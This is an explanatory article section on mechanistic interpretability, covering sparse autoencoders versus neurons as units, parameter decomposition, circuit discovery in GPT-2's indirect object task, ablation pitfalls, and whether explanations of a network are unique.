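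An imperfect dictionary could still be useful, and in early 2025 several groups tested whether SAEs were. Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues built AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in a model's activations and steering its output towards them. SAEs were not competitive at either task. Plain prompting was best at steering, and a direction computed as the difference between two averages was among the best at detection. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues used SAE entries as inputs to probes where labels were scarce, noisy or unbalanced, since a good dictionary should help most there. The SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. A Google DeepMind team found that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes on SAE entries, and made SAEs a lower research priority.

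These comparisons are somewhat unfair to SAEs, because they involve properties that were already labeled, and a dictionary is most useful when nobody knows what to look for. Still, if the dictionary entries were the model's own variables, it would be surprising that they so seldom helped.

### The return to neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had abandoned neurons too soon. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and starts with vision evidence he had helped to produce. The circuit first used to illustrate superposition seemed to show a car feature spreading into a set of dog neurons. He and Chris Olah had thought the network stored the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination and that, as far as he knows,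 nobody has published a second example.

He attributes most of the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1's late layers to its architecture. When he trained a version with later architectural improvements but the same size and data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated ones. This fits poorly with the superposition hypothesis, which predicts that neurons in smaller models will mix more unrelated concepts.

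His account fits InceptionV1's early layers less well. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to those layers and found curve detectors that no single neuron had revealed, filling gaps in the known set. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found a similar result in another image model, AlexNet, whose neurons were less complete and harder to interpret than its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so better architecture might have helped, but nobody has shown that it removes the hidden curve detectors.

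For language models, Cammarata's main figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. To understand it, one has to know that a neuron in most current models combines two readings of the state:

a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, so the first factor works as a gate that is nearly shut when g · h is well below zero. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector. The activation a can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats the two signs as separate "poles" of the neuron. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones, and that about 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. A neuron with a different main job at each pole can therefore count as two single-job poles.

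The figures from 2023 were much lower. By Cammarata's account, Anthropic researchers who rated neurons in a small one-layer model gave the median neuron 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An automated project at OpenAI, which he worked on, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. These figures come from different models, tools and definitions of success, so the jump to 90% doesn't measure how much more interpretable neurons have become.

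Whether a neuron does one job or several depends largely on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected the letters "iy", grew during training to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. He calls this recursive generalization and counts it as one branching concept. But if any chain of associations can hold a concept together, almost every neuron would count as doing one job. To address this, he proposes watching neurons during training to check that each new branch grows out of something close to it, which wouldn't happen if concepts were packed into a neuron arbitrarily. This is a reasonable test of how neurons form, but it doesn't help someone who sees the trained neuron fire and wants to know whether the text contains "iy" or is about do-it-yourself projects.

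Weak activations make the count even less certain. Cammarata says that a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. He thinks these weaker responses are mostly to related things, but he accepts that the percentage depends on the threshold and advises against taking any single score too seriously.

### Predicting and simulating neurons

In November 2026 a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tried to replace judgements about meaning with measurements. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero on every forward pass raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the strong activations account for most of the model's performance,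 a researcher can largely ignore the weak ones, which are the hardest to explain.

They then took a sample of each neuron's strong activations, traced which earlier neurons drove each one and which later neurons it affected, and grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one whose causal effect far outweighed that of the others. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Because this method groups activations by function, nobody has to judge whether two topics are related, but it still needs a rule for when two sets of connections are similar enough to count as one mode.

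Finally, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Given only the description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the judge estimated the neuron's activation token by token. Tigges and colleagues ablated the neuron and measured the damage to the model's predictions, then substituted the estimated activations and measured how much of the damage this repaired. In the high-activation range, the estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions also let the agents write texts that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

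The 73% figure is the more informative of the two. Random text is an easy contrast, and the description "Colorado" would pass that test even if the neuron also fired on Utah and Wyoming. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds the concern that a description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not hold in situations nobody has yet seen. Part of the original purpose of mechanistic interpretability was to anticipate what a model will do in those situations.

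inneratom-ai (2026) challenged the claim about sparsity more directly in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointing out that the 92.2% figure excludes the shared expert, a small MLP in each layer that processes every token. Tigges and colleagues had left it intact. When its neurons are counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. A more efficient rule, which ranks all the neurons together, keeps 12% for the same rise in loss.

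inneratom-ai also repeated the measurement on 23 models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to hold the rise in loss to 2.9% fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families without experts, by between 1.4 and 6.1 times. Larger models are therefore sparser in proportion, yet an explanation that lists what every important neuron did on a single token gets longer. And a rise of 2.9% may not be as small as it sounds. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, a 4.8% rise in loss was equivalent to losing 73% of the training compute. The conversion will differ in a larger model, but nobody has reported it for this one.

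The router may also account for some of the neatness. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the routing depends less on which token it is, and plans a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

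### What a neuron writes

All these studies rely heavily on the inputs that activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at the output instead. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, and an automated description of those inputs doesn't mention John. But it adds "John" to the residual stream in both cases.

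Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to read the vectors that neurons add. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Facts were spread out, so they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get one wrong, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

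The 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things and shouldn't be combined. The 1% counts simultaneous contributions, so it doesn't measure how many unrelated situations a neuron is used in over its whole range of inputs. It also omits anything the lens fails to detect. If a neuron adds "John" plus something the vocabulary has no word for, the lens may show only "John".

In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, with no further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained ones. Neurons therefore seem to share SAEs' weakness at detection when labels are available, but they need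 no dictionary, and researchers who study the same model start from the same units.

Neurons belong to the MLPs, however, so using them as the unit leaves out the attention layers, and most of what is known about the mango sentence concerns attention heads. A head is a natural unit in the architecture, but attention layers can spread one computation over several heads, and then no single head has a simple description.

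### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids both neurons and heads by dividing up the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a dictionary describes what goes into and comes out of a computation and replaces the computation itself with a simpler one of a different form. This makes it hard to know which weights to edit, or what the network will do on unfamiliar text. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

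W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term, called a subcomponent, computes the dot product V · h, which measures how far the incoming state h lies along V, and outputs the vector U multiplied by that number. Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents leave out, and training keeps it small. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

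Countless different sets of subcomponents add up to W. VPD chooses one by assuming that a network needs only a few of its mechanisms on any given input. A second network assigns each subcomponent, at each token, an importance g between 0 and 1. If g is 0, removing the subcomponent should not change the model's output. To check this, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a number m between g and 1, runs the model with the altered weights, and measures how much its output probabilities change. A subcomponent with g = 1 therefore always stays intact, while one with g = 0 may be kept, removed or scaled to anything in between.

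It would be easier to remove all the unimportant subcomponents together, but that test is too weak. Suppose one subcomponent adds a vector v and another adds −v. Removing both changes nothing, so the weak test could call them unimportant, even though the model depends on each to cancel the other. VPD therefore tries many combinations. It draws some at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible, which is the "adversarial" part. The quantity it minimises during training has five terms, each with its own weight β:

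L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_random + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_remainder

The first two penalise changes in the output under the damaging and the random combinations. The third penalises importance, so that few subcomponents count as necessary for any token, and the last keeps Δ small. The frequency term prevents unrelated mechanisms from sharing a subcomponent. A subcomponent that matters on N tokens receives a penalty of roughly N × log₂(1 + N). The penalty is about 9,970 for one that matters on 1,000 tokens, and about 8,970 in total for two that each matter on a different 500. Splitting a subcomponent in two therefore lowers the penalty if the halves matter on different tokens, but not if both are needed on all 1,000.

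Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters that they had trained themselves. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 stayed in use, and on average 205 of them mattered at each token. When the researchers gave VPD between half and four times the original capacity, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed at about 6,500–7,000, whereas the transcoders showed no such levelling off. The number levels off because of VPD's strict ablation test. If VPD split one mechanism into many narrow copies, the test would sometimes switch the copies marked as unimportant back on, and the output would become too large.

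How well the subcomponents reproduce the model depends on how many are left in. The original model's loss was 2.71. With every subcomponent at full strength and only Δ removed, the loss was 2.72, which corresponds to 82% of the training compute. With random partial removals it was 2.84, corresponding to 27% of the compute, and with only the important subcomponents left in it was between 2.94 and 3.02, corresponding to 8–12%. The last case is the one that matters for an explanation, because a researcher who wants a short account of a behaviour will look only at the important subcomponents. That account would omit a good deal of what the model does. An SAE's account would too, but the SAE figures above are for a single layer, whereas VPD split up every attention and MLP matrix in all four layers.

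The damaging combinations are worse. After 20 steps of searching for one, the model's output had moved by 0.83 in KL divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities. It had moved by 25 after 160 steps and by 40 after 320. For comparison, setting all the weights to zero moves it by about 67. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition does not withstand 160 steps, but that complete robustness might not be desirable. How much robustness would be enough remains an open question.

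They also tested whether the subcomponents make sense by having a judge model pick out the one text on which a subcomponent didn't matter from several on which it did. Once they ignored very low importance values, subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way. VPD also achieved a better balance between the number of pieces used and the increase in the model's loss than those transcoders did, but it no longer had a clear lead when they trained both methods on the same objectives.

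VPD has less competition from other methods in attention layers. Most of the subcomponents it found there stretched over several heads, including a pair that directs attention to recent tokens. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes a further test, in which the researchers found a subcomponent that recognises the eyes of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":(". They changed its output to favour the letter "o", and the model then predicted a shocked face after every pair of eyes. The edit's side effects were about as small as those of ordinary fine-tuning, though fine-tuning still performed somewhat better. An edit that works as predicted is stronger evidence for an explanation than a plausible label is, but this test covered only one subcomponent in a very small model.

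The method's central assumption also has a weakness, which is that importance values could not tell mechanisms apart if a network needed them on every token. A participant in the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* expected trouble with a layer that has many such circuits, but thought the problem would be manageable if the circuits were not in use nearly all the time.

### Where superposition may remain

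The results for neurons and for weights have led some researchers to a narrower version of the superposition hypothesis. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a well-trained transformer near full capacity has something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its neurons. Superposition is needed much more in the stream, because many neurons share few dimensions there. In GPT-2 small, all 36,864 neurons across the 12 layers write to the same 768 dimensions. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved.

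If she is right, the best unit can differ from one part of the network to another. A researcher could study neurons inside an MLP but would still need learned directions, or something like them, for the residual stream, which carries the state between layers. Her view would also explain why neurons can seem fairly easy to interpret even though researchers using probes and lenses find far more concepts in the residual stream than it has dimensions.

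Linsefors, a co-author of the VPD paper, finds further support in its count of subcomponents. The model has 12,288 neurons and fewer than 10,000 subcomponents in use, even with attention included, so the MLPs appear to have enough neurons for all their mechanisms. But the count is reliable only if the decomposition is accurate. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, one when V · h was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. If that is common, the model has more mechanisms than subcomponents, and more mechanisms may share the neurons than the count suggests.

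## Assumptions made when a circuit is read as an algorithm

Once researchers have settled on units, they usually look for a circuit, which describes which units produce a particular behaviour and what each one contributes. In doing so, they assume that a network's components take on specific roles through training, a premise that Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) spell out in *Unboxing the Black Box*.

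### How researchers find a circuit

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compare manual and automated discovery. Between them, the two approaches involve five steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that produce it, and a number that measures it. For the mango sentence this is usually the margin, the score of "Juana" minus the score of "Kristi".
2. Choose the smallest parts to consider, such as attention heads and whole MLPs, or single neurons.
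3. Intervene on each part, or on each connection between parts, and record how much the measure changes.
4. Keep whatever has a large effect and prune the rest.
5. Work out what each remaining part does.

In manual work, researchers alternate between intervening and interpreting. Automated methods score and prune connections, but researchers still have to interpret the result. ACDC, from 2023, repeatedly removes the connections whose patching changes the output least. This takes many forward passes, so a later method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate all the effects together.

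The induction circuit, for example, continues text of the form [A] [B] … [A] with [B]. Davies and Khakzar illustrate it with "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", where the next token should be "ley". The circuit needs two heads in different layers. At the first "ley", a previous-token head records that the token before it was "Durs". At the second "Durs", an induction head attends to the position with that record and raises the score of its token, "ley", as the next token.

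Wang and colleagues checked for this mechanism in GPT-2 small using sequences of 100 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once. Grammar and meaning don't help predict such text. Two of the heads they had found in the mango task attended to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token and raised its score, as the explanation requires.

### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues' own circuit for the mango task was, as far as they knew in 2022, the largest attempt to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. They worked backwards from the output with a method called path patching. They took one head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names and inserted it into the run on the original sentence, while holding all the other heads at their usual values. The change could then reach the output only directly or through MLPs. Once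 they knew which heads affected the output, they looked for the heads that affected those, and so on. They sorted the 26 heads they found into seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Reported role in the mango sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record the first "Kristi" at the next token, "found" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "Kristi", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
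| Induction | 4 | At the second "Kristi", attend to "found" and signal the same repetition |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At "to", pass on the signal and turn the name movers away from "Kristi" |
| Name mover | 3 | At "to", attend to "Juana" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At "to", lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

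The evidence is strongest for the name movers. On average, they gave 59% of their attention to the correct name. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the states of many names through each head's copying weights and then through the model's final matrix. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

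The full model's average margin was 3.56. When the researchers replaced every head outside the circuit with its average, the margin changed by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. Each head in the circuit also made a difference of at least 1% in some test. In a harder test, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the margins. Searching for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left the margins 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the original margin. The circuit therefore reproduces the model's normal behaviour fairly well but leaves out much of what the model can use when those heads are removed.

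### How the intervention changes the ranking

Step three depends on what a researcher puts in place of a component's output. Suppose component A adds 5 to the margin on every sentence, a constant preference for "Juana" that other components cancel. Component B adds 2 when "Juana" is correct and −2 when "Kristi" is correct. If half the sentences are of each type, the interventions change the margin by these amounts:

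| | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Patching from a sentence with the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Zero ablation ranks A first, although only B carries any information about the answer. This happens because zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation (*Thinking Sparks!*, 2025). Patching also supplies wrong information, so B's effect doubles.

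The result of mean ablation also depends on which sentences are averaged. Suppose component C adds 3 whenever a name is repeated and 0 otherwise. Every sentence in the mango task repeats a name, so C's average output over the task is 3 and mean ablation changes nothing. Its average over sentences with three different names is 0, so using this average instead removes the 3 and reveals C's effect. Wang and colleagues used the second kind of average for this reason.

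*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a component's output with the constant that reduces the model's performance least. Any remaining drop in performance then can't be due to a badly chosen constant.

Such differences occur in real models. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) compared zeroing and swapping in GPT-2 small on factual prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". Replacing the first MLP's output at the last token with its output for "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the correct answer from first place to 95th. Over many pairs of prompts, the mean squared change in the margin was 2.3 times as large for swapping as for zeroing. Swapping did much less damage when both prompts posed the same kind of question about different subjects. This suggests that the MLP's output gives later layers information about the kind of question, which zeroing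 alone would not have revealed.

The choice of replacement values in an ablation doesn't always matter. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating a group of heads made it return to ordinary addition every time, whether their outputs were replaced with zeros, averages or values from particular examples.

### States the network never produces

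All of these interventions can create internal states that never occur when the network runs normally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disc.

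This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But suppose a later neuron computes max(0, x + y − 1.5). On the disc, x + y is at most about 1.41, so the neuron always outputs 0. At (1, 1) it outputs 0.5. If that output happens to favour the answer the researcher predicted, her experiment succeeds through a mechanism the model never uses.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways of this kind in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt. After an intervention had produced the predicted answer, the researchers switched the pathways off to see whether the answer depended on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, distance from the nearest natural state identified misleading interventions less well than guessing, although such interventions might be expected to move the state furthest.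 Interventions that had been trained to produce the right answer were especially likely to work through the planted pathways. With the more detectable kinds of pathway, 81–100% of these interventions' successes on this task came mainly through the planted pathways.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of the problem. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of one optimised intervention's successes on a subject–verb agreement task depended on unusual activity in later layers. However, Liu and Chen had deliberately kept this intervention away from the direction known to work. Their check is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual. These results are fairly reassuring about simple patching in GPT-2 small, but less so about optimised interventions in larger models.

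### Components that compensate

Ablation can also fail to reveal an important component because others make up for its loss. Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers and were surprised that the margin fell by only 5%. This led them to discover eight backup heads that had taken over. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network.

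Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment on their own prompts, and the margin changed by 0.28 from 2.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. A researcher who tests one head at a time will therefore underestimate both groups. Gong and colleagues' remedy is to give each remaining head u a score based on two ablations:

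score(u) = effect of removing u when the name movers are gone − effect of removing u when they are present

If someone picks one of the eight known backups and one other head at random, this score ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model. When the researchers first removed three other heads, which damaged the model by a similar amount, the method no longer found the backups, so it isn't just detecting heads that matter in any damaged model. The method requires researchers to know the main components already.

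Compensation makes it harder to decide what a circuit should include. The backups contribute little in an ordinary run, so an account of how GPT-2 completes the mango sentence could reasonably omit them, but an account of what would happen if someone disabled the name movers would have to include them.

### Whether the parts are at the right scale

Davies and Khakzar name three assumptions that researchers make in circuit discovery even when the interventions work as intended. One is that the researchers have chosen parts of the right size. Wang and colleagues looked for their circuit only among attention heads. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of those MLPs together left the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads in their circuit therefore depend on MLPs that the explanation leaves out.

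Automated methods can now compare circuits at different scales. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, once from attention heads and whole MLPs and once from individual neurons. They extracted a circuit for each prompt, then built a task circuit from the components that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits. For heads and MLPs, the task circuit typically covered 89% of a single prompt's circuit, but ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. For neurons, the coverage was about 4% and the difference in accuracy loss was 29.4 points.

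Large parts thus recur because most tasks need them, while neurons are specific to a task but vary from prompt to prompt, so neither scale gives a set of parts that is both stable and specific to the task. Sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons in the one model tested. The scoring method also matters. The circuits that EAP-IG and a rival method found for the same task overlapped less in their heads and MLPs than the circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks.

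Researchers often test a circuit by keeping all the outgoing connections of its selected parts, including those the discovery method pruned. Makou and colleagues found that this raised circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A short list of parts may therefore seem sufficient because of connections that nobody has explained.

### Whether each part does one job

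The induction heads in the mango circuit are a counterexample to the assumption that each part performs a single operation. Induction heads usually raise the score of the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, which here would be "found". In this circuit, their output instead gives later heads the position where the repeated name first occurred. A label based on a head's behavior on one task was therefore a poor guide to its contribution on another.

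A head's label can be imprecise even within a single task. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had called a previous-token head. In 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

Li and Subramani's results also count against the assumption that components simply specialise by task. When they ablated the heads and MLPs that appeared in one task's circuit but not in another's, this usually harmed other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit contained them. The exception was addition, where the ablation removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

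One could save the assumption by describing jobs more abstractly. Li and Subramani suggest that models may reuse general operations, such as retrieving an item from earlier in the text, across many behaviours. An induction head might then have the single job of finding what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, with later heads using the result in different ways. This is reasonable, but as with Cammarata's broad definition of a neuron's job, a more general description explains less about any particular sentence.

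### Whether the algorithm has to come first

In 2024 Davies and Khakzar wrote that, to their knowledge, every circuit found in a real language model had required researchers to specify the full algorithm in advance. This claim was too strong even for the indirect object identification circuit, though Wang and colleagues chose that task partly because it has an algorithm people can understand. The backup heads, the negative name movers and the unusual use of induction heads were not part of any algorithm they had written down.

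Automated methods show more clearly that a circuit can be found without first proposing a procedure. ACDC and EAP-IG take a behaviour, a measure and pairs of prompts as input. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, also do without interventions. They record activations during ordinary runs and predict each component's activation as a weighted sum of earlier ones. A penalty on the weights sets most of them to zero, and the remaining weights become the circuit's connections. On a benchmark of 16 artificial tasks and the indirect object task, the resulting circuits were about as accurate as those from intervention methods and took much less time to find.

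Yin and colleagues claim only to recover a skeleton of which components depend on which. They don't claim to measure the causal effect of each connection, so researchers still have to confirm the important connections by intervening on them.

Researchers can therefore find a circuit without a hypothesis about its algorithm, but they still need other hypotheses. They have to notice a behaviour, then choose the parts of the model to patch and the pairs of prompts to use. The prompts affect which components count as relevant. If both prompts in every pair call for a name, patching between them won't find the components that establish that the next word should be a name.

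AI agents have begun to automate the final step, assigning roles. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, the components of six published circuits. For each component, the agent proposed several hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and revised its account, typically over four or five rounds. Its descriptions were competitive with those of human experts. But the underlying model could also list the heads of the mango circuit and their roles from memory. When the researchers heavily scrambled the experimental results, the agent's accuracy fell, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. Still, its score on famous circuits probably overstates how well it would do on a new circuit.

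### From a location to a procedure

Locating a circuit doesn't determine which algorithm it carries out. The same 26 heads could run either of the two algorithms for the mango sentence, the one that tracks the repeated name or the one that tracks the order of the names.

Wang and colleagues tested what the S-inhibition heads pass on by replacing their outputs with those from altered sentences. In one test, the altered sentences repeated the other name but kept the repeated name in the same position, as in "Kristi and Juana found a mango. Juana gave it to". Depending on the algorithm, this replacement should have either switched the answer to "Kristi" or changed nothing. Instead, the model still favoured the original answer, but its average margin fell by half, from 3.55 to 1.77.

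Another test repeated the same name but moved its first mention, as in "Kristi and Juana found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The margin became −0.99, a weak preference for the wrong name. The heads therefore carry both kinds of information, with position having the larger effect, so neither algorithm describes them correctly. The label "order" may also be wrong, because Wang and colleagues suspect that the position signal mostly records how far apart the two mentions are.

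"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests sentences in which both names occur twice, such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Juana had a good day. Kristi gave it to". The three-step procedure removes every repeated name, so it has nothing left to output. GPT-2 small still preferred the correct name about 77% of the time, although the average difference between the two names' logits dropped to 1.23. When the extra sentence mentioned the giver instead, the model was wrong only 0.4% of the time, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. The procedure correctly predicted that repeating the second name would make the model less accurate, but it cannot explain how the model usually found the answer anyway.

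## Whether a behaviour has only one explanation

Wang and colleagues' tests counted against both algorithms proposed for the mango sentence. Even if a third algorithm passed every test, others might pass too, and then the tests would give no reason to believe the third over the others.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if, given its assumptions, enough data would determine the values of its parameters. The model y = (a + b)x is not identifiable, because data can show that a + b is 5 but not whether a is 2 or 3. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the stated criteria. When several explanations fit equally well, researchers often speak of the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

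Explanations can also differ without conflicting, for example when they describe a system at different levels in Marr's sense. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour at the same level of detail and either propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Listing every explanation of a small network

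They trained networks with only feed-forward layers, small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tried the two strategies that interpretability researchers use.

One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The researchers deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. To interpret a circuit, they chose a cut-off for each neuron, counted activations above it as 1 and the rest as 0, and looked for logic gates that would produce these values. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

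The other strategy is to pick an algorithm and then locate it. They took two formulas for XOR and tried every way of matching the formulas' intermediate values to groups of neurons. To test a match, they patched in the neurons' activations from another input and checked whether the output was what the formula gives after the same swap. They found 159 matches that passed every test, including some for each formula.

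A second XOR network, which they describe in more detail, shows how this can happen. In one of its circuits, the last hidden layer has two neurons, P and Q. The researchers found two workable cut-offs for each:

| Inputs | P, cut at 0.151 | Q, cut at 0.777 | P, cut at 0.397 | Q, cut at 0.987 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

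With the lower cut-offs, P stands for "the inputs are equal", and the network can get its answer by reversing P. With the higher ones, Q stands for "the inputs differ", and the network can pass Q on as its answer. Both algorithms are on the researchers' list and give the right output for every input, but the first does not use Q, and the second does not use P. The ambiguity arises partly because each neuron takes three distinct levels, so any yes-or-no reading loses a distinction that the network makes.

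The counts exaggerate the variety, though. The researchers list 24 interpretations of this circuit, but many differ only in how a gate would treat a combination of values that no input produces. On the four possible inputs, there are only six different readings of the neurons. Interventions narrow the choice further, but not to a single explanation. Changing P alone would rule out at least one of the two algorithms above, because the resulting output couldn't match both. When the researchers used swaps to test 56 formulas for XOR on this network, only four survived.

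As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

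Nobody can make such a list for a language model. But the researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can connect to each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if it has any. Language models perform far more tasks than this network, which may reduce the number of explanations, but they also have far more parts where explanations could be found.

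### Clocks and pizzas

These are all rival explanations of a single network. Networks trained separately on the same task may also learn different algorithms. Researchers have studied this mostly with modular addition, in which the network is given a and b and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. On a 12-hour clock, p is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with p = 59.

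Many of these networks place each number on a circle, at the point

E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p

and k is a whole number that sets the spacing. In the "clock" algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, the network adds the two angles. It then gives each candidate answer c the score

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the correct sum. To add angles, the network has to multiply coordinates, and attention can do this.

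In the "pizza" algorithm, the network takes the midpoint of the two points instead. On an ordinary clock with 0 at 0°, 10 and 3 lie at 300° and 90°. Their midpoint lies in the direction 15°, and doubling this gives 30°, the position of 1. The network can do this with absolute values, which an MLP computes easily. The score becomes

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

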